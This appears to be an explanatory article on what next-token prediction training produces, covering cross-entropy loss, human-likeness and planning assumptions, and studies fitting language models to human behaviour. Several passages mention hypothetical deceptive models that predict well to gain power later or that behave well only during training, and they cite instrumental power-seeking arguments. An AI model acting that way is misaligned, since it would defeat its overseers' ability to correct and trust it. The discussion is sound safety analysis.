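# Assumptions about what text-prediction training produces: human-like thinking and the absence of long-term planning

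## Next-token training and two assumptions about its result

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers adjust the network until it gives high probability to what people actually wrote, then train it further into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Many arguments about AI safety depend on assumptions about what this process produces. Two are common, and both are conclusions about how a trained system works internally, based on the task it was trained on. The human-likeness assumption is that a system trained to predict human text will think as humans do. The no-planning assumption is that a system trained only to predict the next piece of text will not plan for long-term results.

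### How the training works

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers that start out random.

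The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that occurred. For a stretch of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where p₁ is the probability of the first token given everything before it, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on. Suppose the text reads "She opened the door" and the network, given "She", has three tokens to predict. It gives "opened" a probability of 1/8, since many verbs could stand there. It gives "the" 1/2 and "door" 1/4. With natural logarithms the three terms are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.39. A probability of 1/2 for "door" would have brought it down to 1.16. Confident mistakes cost far more: a token that occurs after the network gave it one chance in a thousand adds a term of 6.91.

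Training then lowers the loss by gradient descent. The training program calculates how fast the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. For a single prediction, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the token that occurred and p for every other token, where p is the probability the network gave that token. In the example, "opened" had a probability of 1/8, so the step raises its score with a strength of 7/8. If "closed" had a probability of 1/16, the step lowers its score with a strength of 1/16. The next prediction starts from "She opened" even if the network gave another token a higher probability, because the text already exists.

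After many such steps the developers have a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. A base model continues documents, so it can serve as a crude assistant if the document looks like a dialogue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, mentions an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

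Companies now rely mainly on post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It can use example answers, human judgements of which answer is better, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and the training program strengthens whatever earned a high reward. In reinforcement learning, unlike in the scheme above, the model writes the text itself, and the reward may come only after thousands of tokens. A claim about systems trained *only* to predict the next token therefore applies to base models, and extending it to the products people use requires further argument.

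### What the loss leaves undetermined

Gradient descent reduces a loss that depends only on the probabilities the network outputs. Two networks that give the same probabilities on the training text therefore have the same loss, even if their internal computations are very different. The network's architecture also rules out few of these computations, since *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deep networks can approximate any continuous function.

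A model can predict the same text using different computations. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes an understanding of the algorithm for multi-digit multiplication, but more than one algorithm works. Multiplying column by column and subtracting 347 × 2 from 347 × 30 both give 9,716. A worked solution constrains the model more than a bare answer does, because the intermediate lines have to be right too, but the model need not do the computation in the order of those lines.

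Similarly, good performance at prediction does not by itself show what a whole system is like internally. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists nine things that a capable language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator with a repertoire of humans, a predictive model of the world, and a deceptive agent that predicts well in order to gain power later. These could act very differently in situations unlike the training data.

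Researchers have produced that kind of divergence on purpose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) on a reinforcement-learning agent, a simpler system than a language model. The experimenters trained the agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that held yellow gems and red diagonal lines, where it tended to go for the gems. Training had never separated colour from shape, so the reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow objects and with seeking diagonal lines.

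The agent favoured colour because of its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A claim about what a system has learned, beyond its behaviour on the training data, needs either an argument from inductive bias or an observation of the system. Arguments from inductive bias usually appeal to simplicity or reuse. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a goal of prediction is simple to encode in a network that already models the world, so a deceptive goal has little advantage in simplicity. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training will tend to reuse the machinery for imitating people that a base model already has, much as evolution adapted one forelimb into wings and flippers. Both arguments are plausible but hard to check in advance, because nobody has a precise measure of which internal programs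 are easy to find by gradient descent.

Studying a trained model can reveal things that an argument from its training task would not have suggested. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model represents the position in the line along a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line's length by an operation that amounts to rotating such curves. The model was doing plain next-token prediction, but nothing in the description of that task points to this method. The post compares this to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, although a person doing a sum thinks about neither.

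### The human-likeness assumption

"Thinks as humans do" can mean several things, which the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing information-processing systems help to separate. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains these levels. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how neurons or the units of an artificial network realise them. Ku and colleagues illustrate the difference with birds, which all fly under the same aerodynamics but flap and soar differently depending on the species.

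When *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) brought Marr's levels of analysis to the field, "the algorithm" could mean the learning algorithm, such as gradient descent. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) instead applies the levels to the trained model, where the algorithm is whatever procedure the network learned. The human-likeness assumption concerns the trained model. Its weakest version is that the model gives the same answers as people, including the same mistakes. A stronger version is that the model reaches those answers by the same algorithm, with similar concepts and steps, though nobody proposes that the implementation is the same.

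If a model and a person used the same algorithm and had the same information, they would give the same answers. But matching answers don't imply a shared algorithm, as the two ways of reaching 9,716 show. Even the weak version can fail in ways that are predictable from the training task. Ku and colleagues report an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. McCoy and colleagues had derived from the training objective that models would generally do better when the correct output is more probable. So the objective can be used to predict some behaviour, and this prediction is evidence against human-likeness.

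Marr's scheme does not cover the further claim that the model has the same motives as people. Two estate agents can value a house by the same method, one to advise the buyer and the other to cheat him. Similarly, a model that uses the same method as people does not necessarily share their motives.

The safety benefits that people hope for, such as readable reasoning, depend on the stronger versions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast systems whose behavior we can explain by beliefs and desires with AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a championship match looked like an error to expert commentators but proved decisive. They place their hope in language agents, programs that store goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to act on them. They start from an estimate of about 10% for the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control, given AI of general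 human-level ability, and think language agents should lower it roughly tenfold. The stored sentences are readable by design, but the argument also requires the language model to process them as a person would understand them, so it assumes something close to human-likeness.

The other hoped-for benefit is familiar values. Marks and colleagues expect that dangerous behaviour in AI assistants would come from recognisable human traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and that the network would represent deception by an assistant much as it represents deception by people in its training text. Auditors would then know what to look for, although this would not guarantee that the assistant behaves well. Marks and colleagues attribute this psychology to the assistant character, the simulated speaker whose text the model produces, and say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour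 the character explains.

### The no-planning assumption

The no-planning assumption is that a system trained on a short-sighted task will have no long-term aims. The reasoning is that each term of the loss depends on the probability of one token, in a text that the model's output cannot alter, so training gives no credit for an output's later effects. The conclusion drawn is that the trained system has no aims about those effects and does not choose its outputs to influence them.

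For a base model, the formula confirms the starting point, and the statement about credit follows if "brings about" means effects on the world outside the network. The last step is weak because it assumes that a system's aims reach no further than the task it was selected for, which is not generally true of selection. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of monks who take vows of celibacy, although human brains evolved under selection for reproduction. A low loss also does not rule out the deceptive agent on Hubinger and colleagues' list, since such an agent would predict each token well for its own reasons. "Short-sighted" has at least three meanings here, which require different evidence.

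If the inference held, it would remove a central worry about advanced AI. Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2014) argued that some means, such as gaining power, help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all seek them. A system with no goals beyond the current token has no use for power. It also has no reason to deceive its trainers by behaving well in training and differently afterwards, because the benefit would come only later. Hubinger and colleagues rely on such a view when they assume a predictor that makes each output the best prediction available. They write that it would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

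That exception exposes a tension between the two assumptions. People plan, sometimes decades ahead, so a system that fully shared human methods and motives would also plan, contrary to the no-planning assumption. Both assumptions can hold only if they apply to different things. For instance, the simulated character could be human-like while the network that produces it has no aims.

### Both assumptions as training rationales

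Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a format for such claims, called a training story, in his 2021 essay *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* A training story consists of a training goal and a training rationale. The goal describes in mechanistic terms the kind of system the developers want and explains why any system that fits the description would be desirable. The rationale explains why the training should produce that system. It identifies the constraints that training imposes and the "nudges" that favour the intended system over others that satisfy the same constraints.

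| Part of the story | Human-likeness | No planning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: specification | A system that reasons with human concepts and steps, for human ends | A predictor that sets each token's probabilities without regard to later results |
| Goal: desirability | People can follow its reasoning and recognise its motives | It has no use for deception or power |
| Rationale: constraints | High probability for text that people wrote | High probability for each next token |
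| Rationale: nudges | The easiest way to predict human text is to reproduce the thinking behind it | Working out long-term results costs effort and does not lower the loss |

Both assumptions belong to the rationale, since each says that a certain kind of training will produce a certain kind of system. Someone can doubt that text prediction produces a readable, familiar system or an aimless predictor and still agree that either would be safe. The constraints are hardly in dispute and are nearly the same for both assumptions, so each assumption depends on its nudges, which are claims about inductive bias.

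Hubinger's example was a network that classifies pictures of cats, with the goal that it use the same visual cues as people. That story turned out to be partly wrong, since image networks depart from human visual heuristics even where their labels match ours. He also warned that a rationale based only on inductive bias has to be right before training begins, because it includes no way to check which system training has produced.

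## What the prediction loss rewards and what it leaves open

The cross-entropy loss settles exactly which probabilities score best. Suppose that in a given context the next token is x with probability q(x), counted over all the text from which the training documents come, and that the model gives x the probability p(x). The expected loss in that context is −Σ q(x) log p(x), summed over the vocabulary. Writing log p(x) as log q(x) − log(q(x)/p(x)) splits it into two parts:

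−Σ q(x) log p(x) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

The sum −Σ q(x) log q(x) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and does not depend on the model. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between text and model. It is never negative, because log z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, and it is zero only when p and q agree on every token. The lowest possible expected loss is therefore the entropy, and a model reaches it only by reproducing the text's probabilities.

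Suppose "She opened the" continues with "door" half the time, "window" a quarter of the time, and "letter" a quarter of the time. With base-2 logarithms, which give the loss in bits, the entropy is 1.5 bits.

| Model's probabilities for door, window, letter | Expected loss (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.34 | 1.84 |

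Suppose people fairly often use each of three words to continue a passage. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the most common word has a much higher loss than one that gives all three equal probability. Training therefore rewards a model for matching how often people write each word, including their rarer choices and their mistakes.

The loss over a whole collection of text averages these sums, weighting each context by how often it occurs, so contexts that never occur have no effect. The loss depends only on the model's outputs, so an impossibly large table with an entry for every context would have the same loss as a network that understood the text, if both made the same predictions. The entropy also doesn't measure how hard the next token is to work out, since a token may be almost certain given the context and still take an enormous amount of computation to find.

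### Why prediction can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting all the text on the internet is harder than being any of the people who wrote it. He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text could not become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Some of that text reports the results of experiments, or news that nobody foresaw. Some of it took days to write, while a network has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token. Writers also make errors, and predicting which error someone will make requires knowing things about that person that the person does not. Since the task is both different from being human and harder, Yudkowsky thought it would be surprising if the systems trained on it ended up thinking as humans do.

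In one of his examples, each line of a list gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Someone can write such a line by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model processes the line from left to right, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes that follow.

Suppose that a text gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, each with 100 binary digits. There are about 9 × 10²⁷ primes of that size. A model that cannot factor the product can do little better than to spread its probability evenly over them, which gives a loss of about 93 bits on the first prime. A model that can factor only has to guess which of the two primes comes first, so its loss is at most about one bit. The second prime then follows by division. Since the entropy is at most one bit, nearly all of the 93 bits are divergence, and the ideal predictor would have to factor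 large numbers to eliminate it.

A trained network almost certainly will not learn to factor these numbers. If one line in a billion is of this kind, factoring saves about 92 bits on that line, or 0.00000009 bits per line on average. Anything the network learns about ordinary prose that saves a thousandth of a bit per line lowers the loss about ten thousand times as much. Gradient descent also works by small changes, each of which has to help, and a half-built method for factoring predicts these primes no better than no method. Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT models would not manage this for primes of significant size. His example shows, as he intended, that a predictor may need more intelligence than the author it predicts. But it describes the lowest possible loss, and what a real network learns also depends on how common each kind of text is, how large the network is and which solutions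 gradient descent can reach.

### Predictor, imitator or simulator

In a long reply to Yudkowsky's post, a critic objected that human brains are also trained on prediction, since they work partly by reducing errors in predicting what the senses will deliver. The critic argued that, without a limit on performance, this task is as hard as predicting the internet. As an example, the critic mentioned a friend who worked on the data that led to the detection of the Higgs boson, which takes a brain that can model the results of a very large number of particle collisions. On this view, people and language models differ in the data they predict and the limits they work under. The critic cites *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023), which compares people to prisoners in Plato's cave who watch shadows on the wall, and GPT to someone in a second cave who can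 only overhear them talk.

The critic also argued that we can't rank two tasks by difficulty without specifying how well each must be done. GPT-4 predicts text better than people could, but it could not do what a typical person does, so neither ranks above the other. A task can also tell us very little about whoever attempts it. For example, some people try to predict lottery numbers, but working out what they would need to succeed tells us nothing about their minds.

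Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve the task, and the critic agreed that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. This refutes the claim that training on human text limits a model to human ability, but it leaves the conclusion about human-like thinking with little support. A later reviewer of the post argued that if the issue is whether models think differently from us, whether the training task is different matters much more than whether it is harder. That seems right, since a network trained to predict only the next day's temperature would have an easier task than being human, and nobody would expect it to think like a human. The same reviewer said the question had become academic by 2024 because developers had added synthetic data and human feedback to text prediction, but it is still relevant to base models, from which the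 later training starts.

Yudkowsky rejects the word "imitator" in the title of his post and "simulator" in its last line. The second term comes from the pseudonymous writer janus, who proposed in Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) that a GPT model resembles a set of physical laws more than it resembles any person. Just as the same laws govern the motion of a rock and of a human being, the same model can continue the words of a character who pursues a goal or of one who does not. Janus called these characters simulacra. On this account, it is a mistake to judge the model's intelligence or honesty from one character's speech. Whether the characters' goals can become the model's own is a separate question.

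Janus calls the model a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that training produced a network that really does the task the developers scored it on. This is an assumption about inductive bias, because a low loss does not establish it.

Several people in the discussion thought "predictor" and "simulator" were compatible descriptions. The network alone is a predictor because it maps a context to probabilities. When software repeatedly draws a token from those probabilities and feeds it back in, the whole system is a simulator because it generates characters and scenes. If every probability were exact, the generated texts would occur with the same frequencies as real ones.

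When the probabilities are inexact, the descriptions can imply different behaviour, as one participant in that discussion showed with cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of seemingly random characters. The string is easy to compute, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. If the training documents give the hash first and then the text, a system whose goal was to produce realistic documents could choose a text, compute its hash, and print the hash followed by the text. Cross-entropy training penalises this because the training document already exists, and a network that chose its own text would give high probability to the wrong characters almost every time. The network gets a lower loss by giving equal probability to every possible character at each position in the hash. Sampling from such a network produces a random string followed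 by an unrelated text.

Another participant objected that if the hashed text is easy to guess in advance, the network could reduce its loss by computing the hashes of the likely texts. The example therefore works only when the hashed text could be any of a very large number of texts. In that case, it shows that the loss rewards accurate probabilities at each position, and that the network produces realistic documents only where it can compute those probabilities.

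### When copying the author is the cheapest method

The same discussion contains the best argument for expecting some human-like thinking. A network has limited parameters and computation, so it benefits from predicting people efficiently. The critic divided human errors into random ones, which are not worth the resources needed to predict them, and systematic ones, which a model can often predict most simply by going through the process that caused them.

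A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, even when the smaller digit is on top, gets 35 for 52 − 27 and 53 for 81 − 34. A network trained to predict the pupil's answers could store every one, or it could work out the correct answer and learn how far the pupil tends to be from it. But the shortest description of the answers is the pupil's own rule, and a network that uses this rule will also predict the pupil's answers to problems it has never seen.

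This supports the human-likeness assumption only if three conditions hold. The human procedure must be short when written in the network's operations, which is different from being easy for a brain. Gradient descent must be able to reach it through a series of small improvements. And there must be no simpler shortcut that predicts the text about as well, such as a statistical association between certain words and certain answers. The pupil's rule probably meets these conditions, since it takes one step per column. A judgement probably does not if its author spent a week reading to reach it and published only the verdict. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) distinguishes cognition from its outputs, and the training data contain only the outputs.

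A language model has to predict everyone who writes, so it may do better by learning broad regularities than by closely imitating each person. The critic noted that a person would do worse than Amazon's software at recommending products to a hundred million customers, but would probably do better with one customer they had studied closely. The critic also expected that some of the clever procedures in a model like GPT-4 would be implicit in human text, and that the network would have found others independently because they helped it predict.

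None of this shows that language models lack cognition, either. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticise the common habit of dismissing that possibility because the models are "just" next-token predictors, and argue that the dismissal needs further justification.

### People and models at the same task

Until 2022, it was unclear whether people or models were better at predicting ordinary web text. By one estimate in circulation, people had a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so a perplexity of 12 means being as uncertain as if there were 12 equally likely tokens. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human some sentences looked and the researchers then extrapolated a curve far beyond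 their data.

In a direct comparison of people and language models, 60 people played a game in which they read web text one token at a time and guessed each token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%.

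Players may have struggled because software splits text into tokens, some of which are odd fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. But this filter also removed rare names, so they could not tell how much of the narrowing came from removing fragments and how much from removing names.

The first game also measured only people's best guesses, while training scores the probability given to the true token. A fairer test needs people's full probabilities, but nobody can state 50,000 of them for each token. The experimenters instead used the fact that the probability of the true token equals 1 divided by a sum of ratios, where each ratio compares some token's probability with that of the true one. In a second game, 54 people saw two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by a small GPT-2 model, and judged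 how likely each was to be the real one. A sample of these comparisons gives an estimate of the whole sum. People again did worse than the small GPT-2 model. This result is weaker than the first because some players found the scoring confusing, and because people are poor at stating calibrated probabilities and the method penalizes poor calibration heavily.

Some language models predicted prose better than people did, even though they wrote it worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and benefits from any clue, even one that has no bearing on whether the text makes sense. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* drew the same contrast between prediction and writing a few months later, but Shlegeris and colleagues had already found it in small models that nobody would have considered intelligent.

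*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that language models may have predicted text better than people partly because they store more general knowledge. That would help explain their advantage, but it would also mean that they predict differently from people. Later work has focused on whether the models' predictions match people's, rather than on which are better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that beyond a certain point, more accurate models fit human reading times less well. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models' predictions with the words people supply when asked to continue a sentence, which are known to differ.

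### Models that outplay their sources

Predicting better than people is different from doing better than them at what they were trying to do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to study whether a model can outperform the people it learned to predict. Their theoretical result follows directly from the decomposition of the loss. Suppose that several players each choose moves with their own probabilities, and that every player is equally likely to have produced any given game position. The best predictor then reproduces the average of their probabilities. The expected quality of moves sampled from that average is the average of the players' qualities, so it cannot exceed that of the best player.

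This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because the two are about different things. An ideal predictor of the list of primes has to be able to factor, even though the lists it generates are no more impressive than the ones people wrote. The extra ability makes its probabilities more accurate but does not show in ordinary samples.

Software can change how the model samples, however, by lowering a setting called the temperature. This makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones rarer, until the model nearly always picks its top choice. Suppose that in one position 40% of players find the good move, while the others scatter over six different blunders at 10% each. Ordinary sampling picks the good move 40% of the time, and sampling at a temperature near zero picks it almost every time. The effect is like a vote among the players in which the most common move wins, which works well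 when their mistakes differ.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each model was trained on text records of Lichess chess games by players rated below a certain level, without being shown a board or told the rules. At very low temperature, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did not surpass its players. The researchers think this is because stronger players differ less in their mistakes, and they found that moves in common positions did vary less in the 1500 model's training games. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where lowering the temperature prevented a serious blunder.

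The gain comes from a step that developers add after training, which removes errors but adds no ideas. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions that a human expert could not devise. A model can therefore outperform each of its sources even when every good move it makes is one they often made.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the work to factual text about invented people and places. They gave each simulated author a mixture of true and false beliefs and trained GPT-2 on what the authors wrote. With 100 authors, each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, because the authors' errors were independent and the true answer was the most common one. Real people often share the same errors, and then choosing the most common answer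 does not help. A model can still do better than any single author if people write mostly about what they know, since the most frequent statements on each subject then tend to come from experts. The theorem about averages does not cover that case, because it assumes all authors are equally likely to write about everything.

Abreu and colleagues also consider questions that no single author in the training data could answer. For example, one author knows which town a woman was born in, another knows which country the town is in, and the question asks for her country of birth. If the training text never contains such a question, the loss doesn't constrain the answer, so a model that has memorised each fact separately and a model that has learned to chain facts together could score equally well in training. Abreu and colleagues expect a model to chain facts if it has a bias towards simple solutions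 and if chaining is simpler than memorising every combination. The ability to answer such questions would then come from the network's inductive bias.

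## How closely language models match human answers, errors and reading times

Researchers can't easily tell in advance whether a network will copy human procedures, but they can measure how well a finished model predicts people. They write out a psychology experiment as text, including what each participant did, and record the probability the model gave to each response. They measure behavioural fit as the cross-entropy loss on the participants' responses alone, excluding the instructions and questions. A lower loss means a better fit.

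### Scoring a model on one participant

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a word-recognition task. The participant sees compound words one at a time and presses E if the word exists in English and R if it does not. This participant correctly pressed R for "descentmajor", "bunkpunk" and "westscheme", and E for "bloodshed", but wrongly pressed R for "seaplane".

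Suppose model A gives the correct key a probability of 0.98 every time, and model B gives it 0.85. With natural logarithms, these invented figures give the following losses.

| Word | Participant's key | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| descentmajor | R | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| bunkpunk | R | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| seaplane | R (wrong) | 3.91 | 1.90 |
| bloodshed | E | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| westscheme | R | 0.02 | 0.16 |
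| Average | | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Model A gives more probability to the correct answers, but it predicts this participant worse than a coin toss would, since a probability of 1/2 for each key gives a loss of 0.69. Model B does better because it allows for mistakes. A real model can also adapt during the session, because its input includes everything up to the current word. After the slip on "seaplane", it could raise its estimate of this participant's error rate.

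The measure tests only the weak version of the human-likeness assumption, which concerns a model's answers and not how it reaches them.

### What post-training does to the fit

Binz and colleagues built a dataset of such transcripts, called Psych-201, by asking researchers to contribute their experiments. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, including gambling choices, economic games, memory tests and judgements of grammar. They then compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families with public parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3.

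Post-training made the fit worse in almost every direct comparison. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow users' requests, worsened it by an average Cohen's d of 0.11, training for step-by-step reasoning by 0.14, and training to handle images by 0.07. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values vary. Binz and colleagues calculated it within each experiment and then averaged across experiments.

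These effects are small, since by convention even a d of 0.2 counts as small. If the losses of two models follow bell curves with the same spread, a d of 0.11 means that a loss picked at random from the post-trained model is higher than one picked from the base model about 53% of the time. The result is convincing because it is consistent across model families, sizes and types of experiment. It also held when the experimenters presented the transcripts in the chat format that post-trained models normally receive, which made the fit even worse.

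The gap has grown over four generations of Qwen models. For instruction-tuned models it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so worse text prediction does not explain the growth. However, these models all come from one company, and the growth looks dramatic partly because the gap was close to zero at first.

Post-training might worsen the fit just by making models more confident. Suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose option B. A base model that gives A a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61. If post-training raises that probability to 0.95, the loss rises to 0.93, even though A is still the model's top prediction and still correct 70% of the time. Binz and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model's top prediction matched the participant's choice. If greater confidence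 were the only cause, post-trained models would have matched at least as often as base models. They matched less often, so post-training must also change which option a model rates most likely.

The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model is a model of human language, so further training can worsen its predictions most in that area. For reasoning, they suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the rules of thumb people use. They did not test these explanations, but they cite a consistent result from Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), who found that base models predict how long people take to read words better than instruction-tuned models do.

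### Describing the participant does not help

Many researchers try to make models more human-like by telling them whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting a short interview before each transcript, in which the participant gave their age, gender, nationality and education, and sometimes a clinical diagnosis or questionnaire scores. The interview barely changed the fit (d = −0.02 to 0.02), even in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

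One possible reason is that the transcript already contains the participant's earlier choices, which may reveal more about them than their age does. Descriptions may still help a model reproduce a group's average answers, as earlier studies found, but predicting one person's choices is a different task.

A richer description did little better in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a scientist's earlier papers and asked them to work out a new research problem as that scientist would. Llama 3.1 scored 3.02 with the papers and 3.03 without them on a five-point scale of how far the result shared the scientist's basic assumptions. This is weaker evidence, because another language model did the scoring and a paper's introduction is a polished account of someone's thinking.

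### Centaur and what it can explain

Further training on human choices can also improve the fit. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presented Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Its training data, Psych-101, was a forerunner of Psych-201 and contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. When the team behind Psych-201 tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data, it fitted people better than its base model by d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even so, the result shows that post-training does not have to make models less human-like.

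The 2025 paper described Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and this claim drew most of the criticism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mechanism. Such a model could fit any data with statistical regularities, even data no human mind produced.

Other critics looked for cases where Centaur does not behave like a human. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly once an experiment departs from the usual set-up. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report carried by the website Kritik Bakis, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They also found that it would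 give reaction times of one millisecond if prompted to. A good average fit on ordinary experiments can hide such differences, because few of those experiments test memory for so many digits.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's output resembles people's in the two-step task, but that this does not show Centaur works under the constraints that theories of human learning propose. In the task, a first choice usually leads to one situation and occasionally to another, and the participant may win a reward in either. Some people repeat whatever first choice they made before a reward. Others use a better strategy and consider whether the reward followed the usual route or the rare one. Many people mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants spread across these strategies much as real ones do.

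A more specific suspicion was that models like Centaur merely continue the pattern of a participant's earlier choices, without using information about the experiment. Xie and Zhu (2025) and Liu and Ding (2025) reported that such a model keeps most of its accuracy when given only those choices, or when the task instructions are missing. Each pair tested four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on their own smaller models, trained on Psych-101 in the same way.

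They removed parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. For example, guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69. If a model's loss is 0.50 with the full transcript and 0.53 without the instructions, it keeps 0.16 of its 0.19 advantage, or about 84%.

| What the model saw | Average share of the advantage that remained |
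|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| No task instructions | 84% |
| Vague descriptions in place of what participants saw and won | −12% |
| Earlier choices only | −26% |

A negative share means that the model did worse than guessing. In the vague version, "a small white triangle" might become "a shape", while the layout of each trial stayed the same. The models used what the participants had seen, and earlier choices and the layout were not enough on their own. But the test may overstate the loss in predictive performance, because the models were not trained on such vague transcripts. A model trained only on earlier choices might predict better than these models did when the experimenters removed the other information.

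Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In the first, participants picked the odd one out of three objects, so trial order carried no information, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In the second, participants chose between money now and more money later, and each offer depended on their last answer. Shuffling changed the predictions in this experiment, as it should.

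This answers the criticism that the models ignore the experiment, but Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that such models are not theories of cognition. They propose using the models as a noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any theory could predict people's choices. If a psychological theory predicts choices much less well than the model does, it fails to explain something systematic in those choices.

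In Oh and Gobet's tests on new participants in familiar experiments, Centaur and eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had losses between 0.509 and 0.537. If such different networks fit people almost equally well, the fit cannot show which of them, if any, works as people do. On 18 unfamiliar experiments the models differed far more, with losses from 0.788 to 1.033. Only three of the fourteen models that Oh and Gobet trained did better on these than the best base model, which had no training on human choices. That base model was larger than most of the trained models, but the result still suggests that much of what the trained models learned was specific to the experiments they had seen.

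### Reading times: better prediction, worse fit

People read expected words faster, so reading times also reveal what readers expect. Researchers measure these times with an eye tracker or by having readers press a key to reveal each word. They then calculate each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gave it, and test how much surprisal helps to explain the reading times.

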